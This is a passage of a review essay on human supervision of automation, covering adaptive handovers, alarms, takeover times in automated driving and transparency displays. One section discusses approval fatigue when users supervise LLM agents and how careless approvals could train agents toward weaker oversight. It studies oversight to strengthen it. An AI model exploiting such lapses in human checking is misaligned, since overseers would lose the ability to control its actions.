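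Designers also have to decide when to switch control between the person and the system. A fixed schedule is simple, but it may return a task at a bad moment. Many researchers propose switching when workload is too high or too low, though according to the naval article this idea is still difficult to make concrete. Signals from the heart or brain could provide a continuous measure, but designers would still have to decide which reading means that the person needs the task back. A calm signal may come from someone who is relaxed and checking carefully, or from someone who has stopped checking.

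### A meta-analysis from 2025

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. The average effects, in standard deviations (Hedges' g), were about 0.35 for task performance, 0.50 for lower workload, 0.40 for trust and 0.30 for safety and failure management. The 95% confidence interval for safety and failure management was 0.05 to 0.55. An effect of 0.30 means that the average participant with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of those without it. At the lower end of the interval, this falls to 52%, which is hardly different from no effect.

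These figures are too uncertain to base a design on. The comparison groups mix manual control with fixed automation, so some of the advantage may come from having automation at all. The safety category combines recovery from failures with situation awareness and detection of critical events, so 0.30 isn't an estimate of how much better people recover. Johnson's method includes statistics on how much the studies disagreed, but she does not report them.

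The confidence intervals are another reason for caution, because those for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average. Different outcomes usually come from different sets of studies, so identical widths would be surprising, and the numbers may be rough approximations.

In her review, Johnson found the largest gains when the person's state triggered the handover, and the smallest and least consistent gains when a drop in performance did, though she gives no separate figures for each trigger. She cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. People under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they could change the level of automation themselves.

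Having the machine take over whenever someone makes mistakes is a poor way to preserve the ability to recover, because the people who most need practice get the least. Johnson found no study that measured skill over the long term. Only two studies tested manual performance after adaptive support. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

### What these designs cost

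The clearest drawback of leaving work to the person is slower or poorer routine performance. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students whose aid only diagnosed the fault took about a third longer to send the right repair order than those whose aid also acted. Designers who accept this drawback need to be reasonably sure that leaving work to the person improves recovery, and the evidence for this is mixed.

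Handing a task back to the person also adds work, sometimes at a bad moment. When Manzey and colleagues removed the aids for the last block, the students rated their workload higher, even though the change followed a short break and no fault was in progress. The increase was largest for those who had used the most automated aid. Other experiments with simulated multitasking have found that workload stays raised after a task switches between person and system, so a system that switches often may add to the workload it is supposed to reduce.

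People may also lose track of who is in control. Johnson describes studies in which the automation changed unexpectedly, so people might fail to take over because they expected the machine to act. Fixed designs largely avoid this problem because the person's share of the work never changes. An adaptive system has to make each change noticeable and leave enough time to respond. Otherwise, changes meant to keep people involved can cause failures.

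### Software agents that ask for approval

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks in many steps, for example by editing files or using other software. They often ask the user to approve certain steps. The user only accepts or rejects an action that the agent has already thought of and selected, so this leaves less of the decision to the person than it seems to. Kaber and Endsley described this passive role in 1997.

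Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users are also pursuing their own goals while they judge whether each step is safe, and the agent produces material faster than they can read it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers' accounts of how tedious this supervision is.

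The position paper reports no experiment, so it cannot show how often people approve something harmful. Developers' accounts are good evidence that approving becomes routine, but weaker evidence that people would miss a dangerous request, because a bored user might still stop when something looks odd. Researchers could test this by putting one harmful request in a long run of harmless ones and counting how many users approve it. Each user could take part only once, as in any test of a first failure.

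AutoCAMS offers a rough laboratory comparison, because the most automated aid in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues also relied on its users' approval. More than a third of them approved its first wrong diagnosis, after 18 correct ones in the main experiment. Someone who uses an agent every day may have approved far more correct actions before the first harmful one, so checking probably seems even less necessary. But the students had no personal stake in the simulated capsule, while an agent's user may care a great deal about the files it edits.

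Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at strategic points, meaning steps that slow users down and make them think. They also want organisations to rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. Lorenz and colleagues' result gives some support for a compulsory pause, but users can wait out a pause without thinking. The generation effect suggests asking users what they would do before showing them the agent's plan. A related reason, given by Mitchell and colleagues, is that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. Answering would take users far more effort than clicking a button, so asking would make sense only for the few actions that are hard to undo.

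Careless approval may also affect later versions of the agent, because developers can train them on people's responses. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, an approval that a user gave without reading the request could teach the system that the action was acceptable.

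## Alerts and takeover requests that make a failure noticeable

An alert is meant to make someone notice when automation fails, without reducing how much the automation does. Unlike leaving work to the person, it therefore does little harm to routine performance. But an alert can only report what some device has detected. An autopilot can signal that it has disconnected because it detects the disconnection, but a diagnostic aid that identifies the wrong valve gives no signal because nothing in it detects the mistake.

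### Failures that no alarm announces

An alarm can stop when people most need it, as the stall warning on Air France 447 did. In his NASA talk, Wickens described a laboratory case in which volunteers practised steering a simulated space robot arm by hand, with a guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked correctly for six trials. On the seventh, the line led into a table and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. Those using the autopilot did worst at handling this first failure, which came without an alert.

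An alarm that relies on the same sensors as the automation tends to fail with it. If a car's camera fails to detect a stationary vehicle, the car won't brake or issue a takeover request. A separate monitor, such as a radar that checks the camera, can catch some of these failures.

Suppose that an alarm covers a share c of all failures, that people notice a share a of the failures it announces, and that they notice a share u of the rest unaided. The share they notice overall is

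c × a + (1 − c) × u

If an alarm covers 60% of failures, and people notice 95% of those and 40% of the rest, they notice 73% in all. If they come to rely on the alarm and notice only 20% of the failures without one, the total falls to 65%. That is still better than 40% with no alarm, but the unannounced failures have become more dangerous. Making the alarm louder or placing it better improves only the 95% figure.

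### Why a rare failure goes unseen

The SEEV model predicts where people look when they have several things to watch. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much a place stands out, and effort is how far the eyes must travel to reach it. Expectancy is how often something changes there. Value is the priority of the task that the place serves, multiplied by how relevant the place is to that task. Wickens gives the formula as a sum, written here with Ef for effort and Ex for expectancy:

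P(look) = S − Ef + Ex + V

Researchers can also give each term its own weight. The result is a score for each place a person might look, and dividing that score by the total for all the places gives that place's share of looks. In the invented example below, a pilot watches the main flight display, the view outside and a small panel at the side of the cockpit.

| Where the pilot may look | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of looks |
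|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main flight display | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 67% |
| View outside | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 29% |
| Side panel | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4% |

The side panel matters almost as much as the main display, but it is far away and nothing on it ever changes. One version of the model for noticing events assumes two looks per second and counts an event as missed if nobody looks at it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 looks. Each look has a 4.2% chance of reaching the side panel, so if looks were independent, the chance that all 15 would miss it would be 0.958¹⁵, or about 53%.

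If a light on the panel starts flashing when the failure occurs, the panel's salience rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Its score also rises to 0.9, its share of looks rises to 28%, and the chance of missing the failure falls below 1%. The light draws the pilot's attention only when there is something to see, whereas a habit of checking the panel would take looks from the main display throughout the flight.

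The same arithmetic shows why a first failure is so easy to miss. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) assigns an expectancy of 0 to a complete surprise and 0.2 to an event that follows an earlier failure. In the example, raising expectancy from 0 to 0.2 would alone cut the chance of a miss from 53% to 16%.

The researchers compared the model with 25 studies of pilots in realistic flight simulators. On average, pilots missed 32% of unexpected events. When the event was outside the window, such as an aircraft on the runway, they missed 50% of first surprises and 23% of later ones. When it was inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both first and later surprises. The lack of a difference surprised the researchers, who suspected that the two sets of studies differed in other ways.

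The model's predictions for six conditions were all within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, with a correlation of .73. With only six points, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also chose the 7.5-second limit because it fitted the data best. The model has done better at predicting where people look. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report a correlation of .85 between its predictions and pilots' scanning in a simulated Boeing 747. The model is therefore more useful for comparing cockpit layouts than for estimating how many failures a crew will miss.

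### Onset, sound and touch

Pilots notice some autopilot failures more readily than others. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1968 simulator experiment by Vreuls and others in which the autopilot failed during the final approach. It either stopped controlling the aircraft or made the aircraft drift slowly. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped (18%) but only 5 of 216 drifts (2%). Without a caution light, they took 15.7 seconds on average to detect that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to detect a drift. A caution light reduced the number of misses. These were not first failures, and the light might matter even more for a first failure.

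Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots with between 290 and 10,000 flying hours. The pilots reacted in 1.1 to 4.9 seconds when the autopilot suddenly rolled the aeroplane. They took 12.7 to 263 seconds to react when the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, drifted slowly. Alerts can help most with failures like this, where the first visible effect is small and grows gradually.

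The type of signal matters because a supervisor's eyes are often busy. Wickens and Kessel (1980) had people either control a moving target or watch a computer control it, and gave them a second task. Mental arithmetic made the watchers worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. The tracking task made people controlling by hand worse at it, but the arithmetic did not. The researchers concluded that watchers detect failures by looking and thinking, while controllers detect them through the feel of the controls. But when Kessel and Wickens tested this by removing the joystick's resistance, people detected failures just as well as before.

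Manual control does not always make failures easier to notice, though. Ephrath and Curry (1977) tested 15 professional pilots in simulated landings with no outside visibility. The pilots missed failures only in the part of the control they were flying by hand. Gawron favours Rouse's 1981 explanation that manual control helps when it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them. An alert can therefore be useful even when the person still does much of the work.

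Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested whether vibration could alert pilots who were visually occupied. Pilots in a simulator had to notice when the cockpit automation changed mode without a command from them. They detected more changes and responded faster when a vibration accompanied the change than when they had only the usual visual indication. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks. The changes recurred, so the pilots had reason to expect them.

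### Putting the display in the middle

In the SEEV example, moving the side panel next to the main display would remove the effort of looking over to it and cut the chance of a miss to about 2%. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested a similar change with twelve people without pilot training, using the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment. They moved the engine display from the edge of the screen to the centre, but people still detected few of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant.

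One possible reason is that people value a display less when they trust the automation. If they believe that the automation is monitoring the engines, the gauges seem less relevant, however near they are. People may also look at a reading without taking it in, as the students in the AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues seem to have done. The formula predicts where people look, which is necessary for noticing but not sufficient.

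Central displays can also make people miss events elsewhere. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the windscreen, so pilots needn't look down. In the studies that Wickens, Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots with such a display missed 36% of unexpected events outside, compared with 27% without one. The difference was larger for a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of the route ahead. Pilots missed 55% of first unexpected events outside with one and 33% without. The picture was so useful for flying that it held their attention inside the cockpit.

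### False alarms and graded alarms

Designers can make an alarm more sensitive so that it misses fewer failures, but then it also sounds more often when nothing is wrong. If failures are rare, even a good alarm is usually false. Let p be the chance of a failure in a given period, h the chance that the alarm sounds if there is one, and f the chance that it sounds if there isn't. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

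p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

If a system fails in one of every 1,000 periods, and its alarm catches 99% of failures but also sounds in 1% of normal periods, only about 9% of the alarms will be real. People who have learned that most alarms are false may ignore them, or they may check every one and neglect their other work.

According to Gawron, Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 39 maritime students a simulated ship's control task in which some alarms were false. The false alarms made the students inspect the systems more often and take longer to solve the real problems. The students dealt with problems one after another, so each false alarm delayed the next diagnosis.

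A likelihood alarm gives a stronger or milder warning depending on how strong the evidence of a failure is. Suppose the alarm above is split into these two levels. A strong warning sounds in 70% of failures and 0.05% of normal periods, and a mild caution sounds for the remaining alarms. A strong warning is then genuine 58% of the time and a mild caution only 3%, so people know which one deserves an immediate response.

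Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones in a laboratory experiment where people also had another task. People with the likelihood alarm trusted it more, complied with its alarms more often and did better on both tasks. They did best when they could also check the alarm against the raw data. Checking also improved responses to the ordinary alarm, but it took time from the other task, which did not happen with the likelihood alarm.

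The grading adds no information about the fault, and it may make weak alarms easier to ignore. In the example, 29 of every 100 failures trigger only the mild caution, which is wrong 97% of the time. A person who sensibly responds to the strong warning first may never get to the caution. Designers should therefore reserve this kind of alarm for systems in which faults that start with weak evidence either develop slowly or soon produce a strong warning. Participants in the experiment experienced many alarms, so its results do not show how people respond to a first failure.

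### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured alerts most thoroughly in automated driving. The standards body SAE International defines levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else and must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The lead time runs from the request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the car reaches the limit of what it can handle.

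*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Across 520 experimental conditions, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to steer, brake or press a button, with averages for single conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows differences between conditions within the same study, which are the best evidence for cause and effect.

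| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer lead time instead of shorter | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without another task* | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a visual request only* | −1.41 s |
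| Vibration instead of a visual request only* | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

A purely visual request is a poor choice because a driver who is reading may not see it. Changes to a request that already includes a sound bring smaller gains. In a statistical model that combined all the studies, a typical driver took over in 2.15 seconds with an audible request and 1.80 seconds when a vibration was added. Zhang and colleagues concluded that new kinds of request may bring only small gains, and recommended preparing and training drivers instead. Requests that indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers faster, but they might still help drivers respond correctly.

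A driver's other task slows a takeover mainly when it occupies the hands. A driver holding a tablet has to put it down and reach for the wheel, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms takes longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend forbidding handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible. A display fixed to the car would be safer, but drivers would still have to look away from it.

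The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for drivers responding to their first takeover request. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Studies also left out drivers who never responded, which lowers the averages further.

The average also doesn't show how many drivers respond very slowly, and those drivers matter most. Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2% of drivers would then take longer than 7 seconds. If a handheld task raised the average to 4 seconds and the standard deviation to 2, about 8% would. In the 129 studies, conditions with slower averages tended to have more variable times (r = .82). The tail may be longer on real roads, because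 simulator sessions seldom include a driver who has fallen asleep.

### How much notice, and how well they then drive

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers who are able to act quickly may have no reason to. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. A fast takeover may therefore be a sign of danger, and their meta-analysis cites experiments in which drivers under time pressure reacted fast but braked or steered too hard. They advise against treating a short takeover time as a design goal.

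Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues as showing that longer lead times make takeovers better as well as slower. But Zhang and colleagues measured only speed and named this as a limitation. The claim about quality comes from narrower work, such as a review of eleven studies by Radlmayr and Bengler (2015), which judged less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, considered 10 seconds adequate. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined performance more broadly. According to Shi and Bengler (2022), their meta-analysis tested the effects of lead time, other tasks and the information given to drivers, and covered only Level 3. It is therefore more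 relevant to cars that issue takeover requests than the Zhang meta-analysis, which also included Level 2, where drivers should already be watching.

Louw and colleagues (2016) reached a similar figure by recording where drivers looked, and recommended directing drivers' attention to a hazard at least 6 seconds before a collision. They took drivers out of the loop in several ways, such as giving them a visual task, and then asked them to attend to a developing event. The groups first looked in different places, but the differences disappeared within a second, and the groups crashed about equally often. At the first critical event, drivers who crashed moved their eyes erratically around the centre of the road as they approached, while the others looked more steadily.

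None of these figures is a safe minimum for every driver. Zhang and colleagues say their own data cannot support such a minimum, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, warn that a very long lead time can also make drivers less alert.

Lead time also depends on what the car can detect. At 120 km/h a car covers about 230 metres in 7 seconds and 330 metres in 10, so to give 10 seconds' notice of a stationary car, its sensors have to recognise that car from 330 metres away, perhaps with another vehicle in between. The designer can give far more notice of the end of a motorway because it is on the map. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles to give drivers enough time.

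### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Drivers of Level 2 cars have to notice many failures without an alert. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, tested what happens when the driver does look. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who had to supervise highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

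In a test-track experiment, reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an object they were looking at. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent this either. With so few drivers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, and results may differ on a busy road. The experiment is still unusually relevant because it used real cars and the conflict came after half an hour without trouble.

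Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the responses of 76 drivers, apparently the same ones. Those who crashed reacted later than those who did not. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, which fits Victor and colleagues' view that the drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

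A takeover request might have corrected that expectation, since it signals to the driver that the car will not act. In a related test-track experiment, the request came before the car in front moved aside to reveal roadworks. All the drivers switched off the automation well before they reached the roadworks, and none crashed. This works only if the system has information about the roadworks in advance, because a Level 2 car cannot issue a request about an object it has not recognised.

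*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, compared how drivers dealt with hazards such as a pedestrian approaching the road, in daylight and after dark. Drivers using the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and left a smaller safety margin than when they drove themselves. But automation significantly affected when they first looked at the hazard in only one type of event, and the researchers suspect that this result was due to chance. Most drivers acted ahead of the hazard when driving manually, but they may have waited to see whether the car would respond when it was steering.

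### Monitoring the driver

Many cars monitor the driver for signs of inattention, for example by measuring the force of the hands on the steering wheel or tracking the eyes with a camera, and issue a reminder if the signs persist. Victor and colleagues showed that these reminders can keep a driver's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, so they are useful when drivers look at a phone or fall asleep. However, the monitoring measures only whether the driver could see a hazard and cannot detect whether the driver intends to act on it.

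Drivers look away without such reminders. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) cites evidence that in hands-off Level 2 driving people look less at the centre of the road, spread their gaze more widely and glance less often at places that matter for safety. The paper argues that warnings should guide the eyes to a particular place, because alerting drivers to a hazard may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that such directional requests did not make drivers respond faster, but speed is the wrong measure if the requests are meant to help drivers choose the right manoeuvre. Evidence on how much partial automation changes drivers' behaviour is still inconsistent, and Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings were mixed.

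Monitoring drivers' attention also creates false alarms and can fail in other ways. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, both Level 2 systems. Some said the system switched itself off because it classified them as inattentive, and a few said this happened while they were supervising it. Others switched it off by accident by applying too much force to the steering wheel. Nordhoff also cites earlier research in which drivers manipulated the steering wheel to appear attentive, or slept while the system was on.

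We can't tell from the interviews how common any of this is, because Nordhoff recruited through online forums and 91% of the participants were men. They do point to a problem with using disengagement as a penalty. If the automation switches off because the driver is inattentive, it returns control to someone who, if that judgement is right, is poorly prepared to take it. The car could avoid this by warning the driver early enough and then slowing to a stop if they don't respond, provided that it can still control itself safely while it waits.

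## Displays that show what the automation is doing

An alert can make a person notice a failure, but the person then has to work out what is wrong. Designers can help by making the automation transparent, which means showing the user what it is doing, why, and what data it is using. The crew of Air France 447 had little of this information, since none of the messages on their screen pointed to the airspeed readings.

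### What a display can show

Researchers use the word "transparency" for several kinds of information. The table shows each kind for an invented case in which an aid advises an air traffic controller to have flight A climb to avoid flight B.

| What the display shows | Example | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Altitudes and paths of all nearby aircraft | The climb leads into flight C |
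| Current action and goal | Climb, to pass above B | The controller has already moved B out of the way |
| Reasons | A and B will otherwise pass too close in four minutes | The aid is using an old flight plan for B |
| Confidence and limits | Low confidence; the aid considers only A and B | Nobody has checked the climb against other traffic |

A widely used scheme by Chen and colleagues (2014) divides automation transparency into three levels. The first covers the automation's goals and current actions, the second adds the reasons for them, and the third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. Wickens also includes a clear view of the raw data the automation is processing. Experimenters have tested different items on this list under the name "transparency", so a good result for one may not hold for another.

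Showing air traffic controllers the raw traffic data can reveal errors that a decision aid's explanations miss. The aid generates its own reasons and confidence ratings, so if it leaves a flight out of its calculation, its explanation will leave out that flight too. A display of all the traffic would show the missing flight, but the controller has to compare the display with the advice, which takes longer than reading a one-line reason.

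### A possible free lunch

Leaving more of the work to the person may improve recovery, but gives up some of the automation's benefit when it works. Wickens asks whether a display could improve recovery without losing that benefit.

He gives two reasons why supervisors may understand a system poorly: they do not choose the actions themselves (the generation effect), and they often cannot see what the automation is doing. If the first reason explains most of the problem, designers have to automate less, which will hurt routine performance. If the second does, better displays should restore understanding without reducing the automation.

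A display that shows what the automation is doing can help people recover from failures without a trade-off only if they can take it in with little effort and look at it often, so it also has to be useful during normal work.

### A side view for air traffic controllers

A conventional radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes crossing paths obvious but leaves controllers to work out how aircraft are climbing and descending. A vertical situation display shows the aircraft from the side, plotting altitude against distance along the ground.

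Wickens combined the results of two experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati. All 48 participants had experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended manoeuvres to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and participants could accept or reject each one. For several blocks the aid was always right. Then, on one trial in six, it recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb, that would have brought the aircraft too close to a third one. Half the participants had the vertical display, and the main comparison was between the two groups on the first of these failures.

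*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and lowered workload by 46.4% compared with working by hand. When the aid first failed, the awareness that controllers gained from the vertical display "offset the performance decrements by 30%". Wickens pooled two experiments, so these percentages may not be based on his sample of 48.

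The 30% that the display recovers could be a share of the loss in performance or a number of percentage points. Suppose controllers resolve 90% of conflicts when the aid is right and 50% when it first fails. With the display, they would resolve 62% at the first failure if it recovers 30% of the loss, and 80% if it recovers 30 percentage points. Wickens describes the reduction in the loss as large and the gain in routine performance as small, which fits the percentage-point reading slightly better.

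The experimenters also measured situation awareness by asking questions about the airspace, such as the relative altitude of a particular flight. Controllers with the vertical display answered better, and Wickens concludes that greater awareness is why they recovered better. That is less certain because awareness improved most when the aid was fully reliable, whereas performance improved most when it failed. The vertical display also shows relative altitude directly, so people who have it should answer that question better even if they understand the aid no better than before.

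The display gives controllers a view of the traffic that would be useful without any automation, but it does not explain the aid. It lowered their workload. A designer who only wants safer recovery need not care about the difference, but the result leaves it largely unclear whether explaining the aid's reasoning would have worked as well.

An experiment with 24 people in each group, each meeting one first failure, can reliably detect only a very large difference. By the formula given earlier for comparing two groups, successful recoveries would have to rise from 50% to about 87%. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* that the aid and the vertical display helped both novice and professional controllers, across different amounts of traffic, even when the aid was imperfect.

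Wickens also acknowledges that the experiments did not include a failure of low-degree automation, such as a tool that only detects conflicts. They therefore show that the display reduced the loss with a high-degree aid, but not whether controllers then recovered as well as people whose simpler tool had failed, which a free lunch would require.

### Plant components and whole procedures

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two of their three experiments, the displays showed the activity of automation built into individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. This kind of automation can change the state of the plant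 without the crew seeing it act. The results appeared to confirm that making this automation visible improves human performance.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to automation that works like an agent, with its own tasks.

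One possible reason is that a protection system has a simple state, which a symbol beside the component can show where the operator is already looking. To follow a procedure, operators must look at a separate display for the current step, the reason for it and the steps to come. Another possible reason is that licensed crews know the procedures well and can often infer what the automation is doing. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct, because the kind of automation and the kind of display changed together.

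The failure in the third experiment matters because procedure automation is the higher degree of automation, so crews using it would gain most from a display that kept them informed. On this evidence, transparency worked better at the lower degree of automation.

### Showing the limits of the process

Ecological interfaces avoid the problem of explaining the automation by showing the physical constraints on the process it controls. The approach goes back to work by Vicente and Rasmussen around 1990. A tank of water gives a simple example. Its level obeys

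rate of change of level = (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

Suppose the tank has an area of 2 square metres, and 100 litres a minute flow in and 100 flow out. The level should stay constant. If it falls by 1 centimetre a minute, 20 litres a minute are going somewhere else. An ecological display draws the two flows and the level together, so the operator can see the mismatch. It would expose a leak even if no designer had thought to write an alarm for one.

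Burns and colleagues (2008) compared ecological displays with traditional ones and a newer user-centred design, using licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The ecological displays improved situation awareness on two measures, but only in scenarios for which the operators had no procedure, and mainly while they were still detecting the problem. This makes sense because a procedure already directs the operator to the readings that matter. The finding applies only to the first steps of recovery, because the study measured what operators were aware of, and an operator who is aware of a fault may still choose or carry out the wrong response.

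An interface of this kind might also help people learn how a process works. That matters because a fault that stops the automation may also take away its displays, leaving people with only what they have learned. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment that compared an ecological interface with instruction for 16 students learning to detect and resolve conflicts. Once back on a normal radar screen, the students who had trained with the interface did not control traffic significantly better, but the sample is too small to rule out a useful gain.

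### Continuous feedback in cars

Seppelt and Lee (2007) applied the same idea to driving in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, but it can brake only up to a limit. Whether it will reach that limit depends on time headway, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed, and time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

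A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 45 metres behind another, has a time headway of 1.5 seconds, however fast it is closing on the car ahead. If it is closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 9 seconds, and gentle braking of about 0.3 m/s² (5² / (2 × 45)) is enough to match the other car's speed before the gap closes. If it is closing at 15 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds and the braking needed is 2.5 m/s², which is more than a system limited to 2 m/s² can provide.

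Seppelt and Lee gave drivers in a simulator a graphic that continuously showed what the automation was doing. When the situation exceeded the system's braking limit, these drivers braked faster and more consistently than drivers without the graphic, and had no collisions. Seppelt and Lee concluded that continuous information about the automation is a promising alternative to warning drivers only when a crash is imminent. A warning comes when the car crosses a threshold, whereas a graphic lets drivers see the limit approaching and brake before they reach it.

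Like an alarm, the graphic depends on the car's sensors, and it will show a clear road if they miss a stationary car. A driver who compared the graphic with the road ahead could notice the failure, which might have helped the drivers in the Volvo experiments who saw an obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. After half an hour without trouble, though, many drivers may have stopped looking at the graphic.

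### From awareness to better decisions

In a systematic review of safety-critical work, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and operator performance without increasing mental workload.

Much of this research asks people to judge a system's information or advice without requiring them to take over from it. For example, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Navigators are a much better sample for this purpose than students, but a navigator who interprets the display correctly has only diagnosed the situation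 and would still have to take control of a moving ship.

Several other experiments use a simulation in which an aid recommends an uninhabited vehicle for each mission and the participant accepts or rejects the advice. In these tasks the aid is typically wrong because circumstances have changed, for instance because the weather has closed a route or the commander has new priorities. The aid is working as designed, and a display of its reasons helps the participant notice what its recommendation leaves out. However, participants usually see many wrong recommendations, so the results apply to people who already expect errors.

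In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, higher transparency helped participants accept and reject advice more accurately and quickly, with lower workload. Feedback given when participants' trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check carefully, did not improve accuracy. Information about the particular decision was apparently more useful than a general instruction to be careful.

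*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. One explanation is that people can use the information to check a recommendation, but without one they have to work out for themselves which facts matter. If so, designers cannot replace recommendations with a more detailed display and expect people to make equally good decisions.

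*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency made decisions faster and reduced how much participants verified the automation. The researchers counted both as benefits. People may verify less simply because the reasons are already on the screen. Less verification may also be an early sign of complacency, as faster decisions seemed to be among users of the most automated AutoCAMS aid. In high-risk missions, by contrast, participants verified more, reported more workload and were better at rejecting wrong advice.

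### More to read in less time

A person recovering from a failure may have little time to read an explanation. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* describes an experiment with the uninhabited-vehicle task in which participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported more workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

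People in a hurry may skip an explanation or read only part of it. For example, if an explanation took 5 seconds to read, it would use a fifth of the time for a 25-second decision and more than two fifths of the time for a 12-second one. Drivers often have less than 10 seconds to take over a car, so they could use only information that is already familiar and visible at a glance.

In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and proposed a display that adapts to its operator. The system would estimate the operator's state and decide what to explain and when, to avoid overloading someone who is already busy. This has the same difficulty as adaptive automation that responds to the person's state. Operators are also likely to be busiest just after a failure,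 when a missing explanation could do the most harm. A simpler solution would be to put the essential information in a fixed place, with details on request, so that operators can learn where to look.

### When an explanation makes wrong advice convincing

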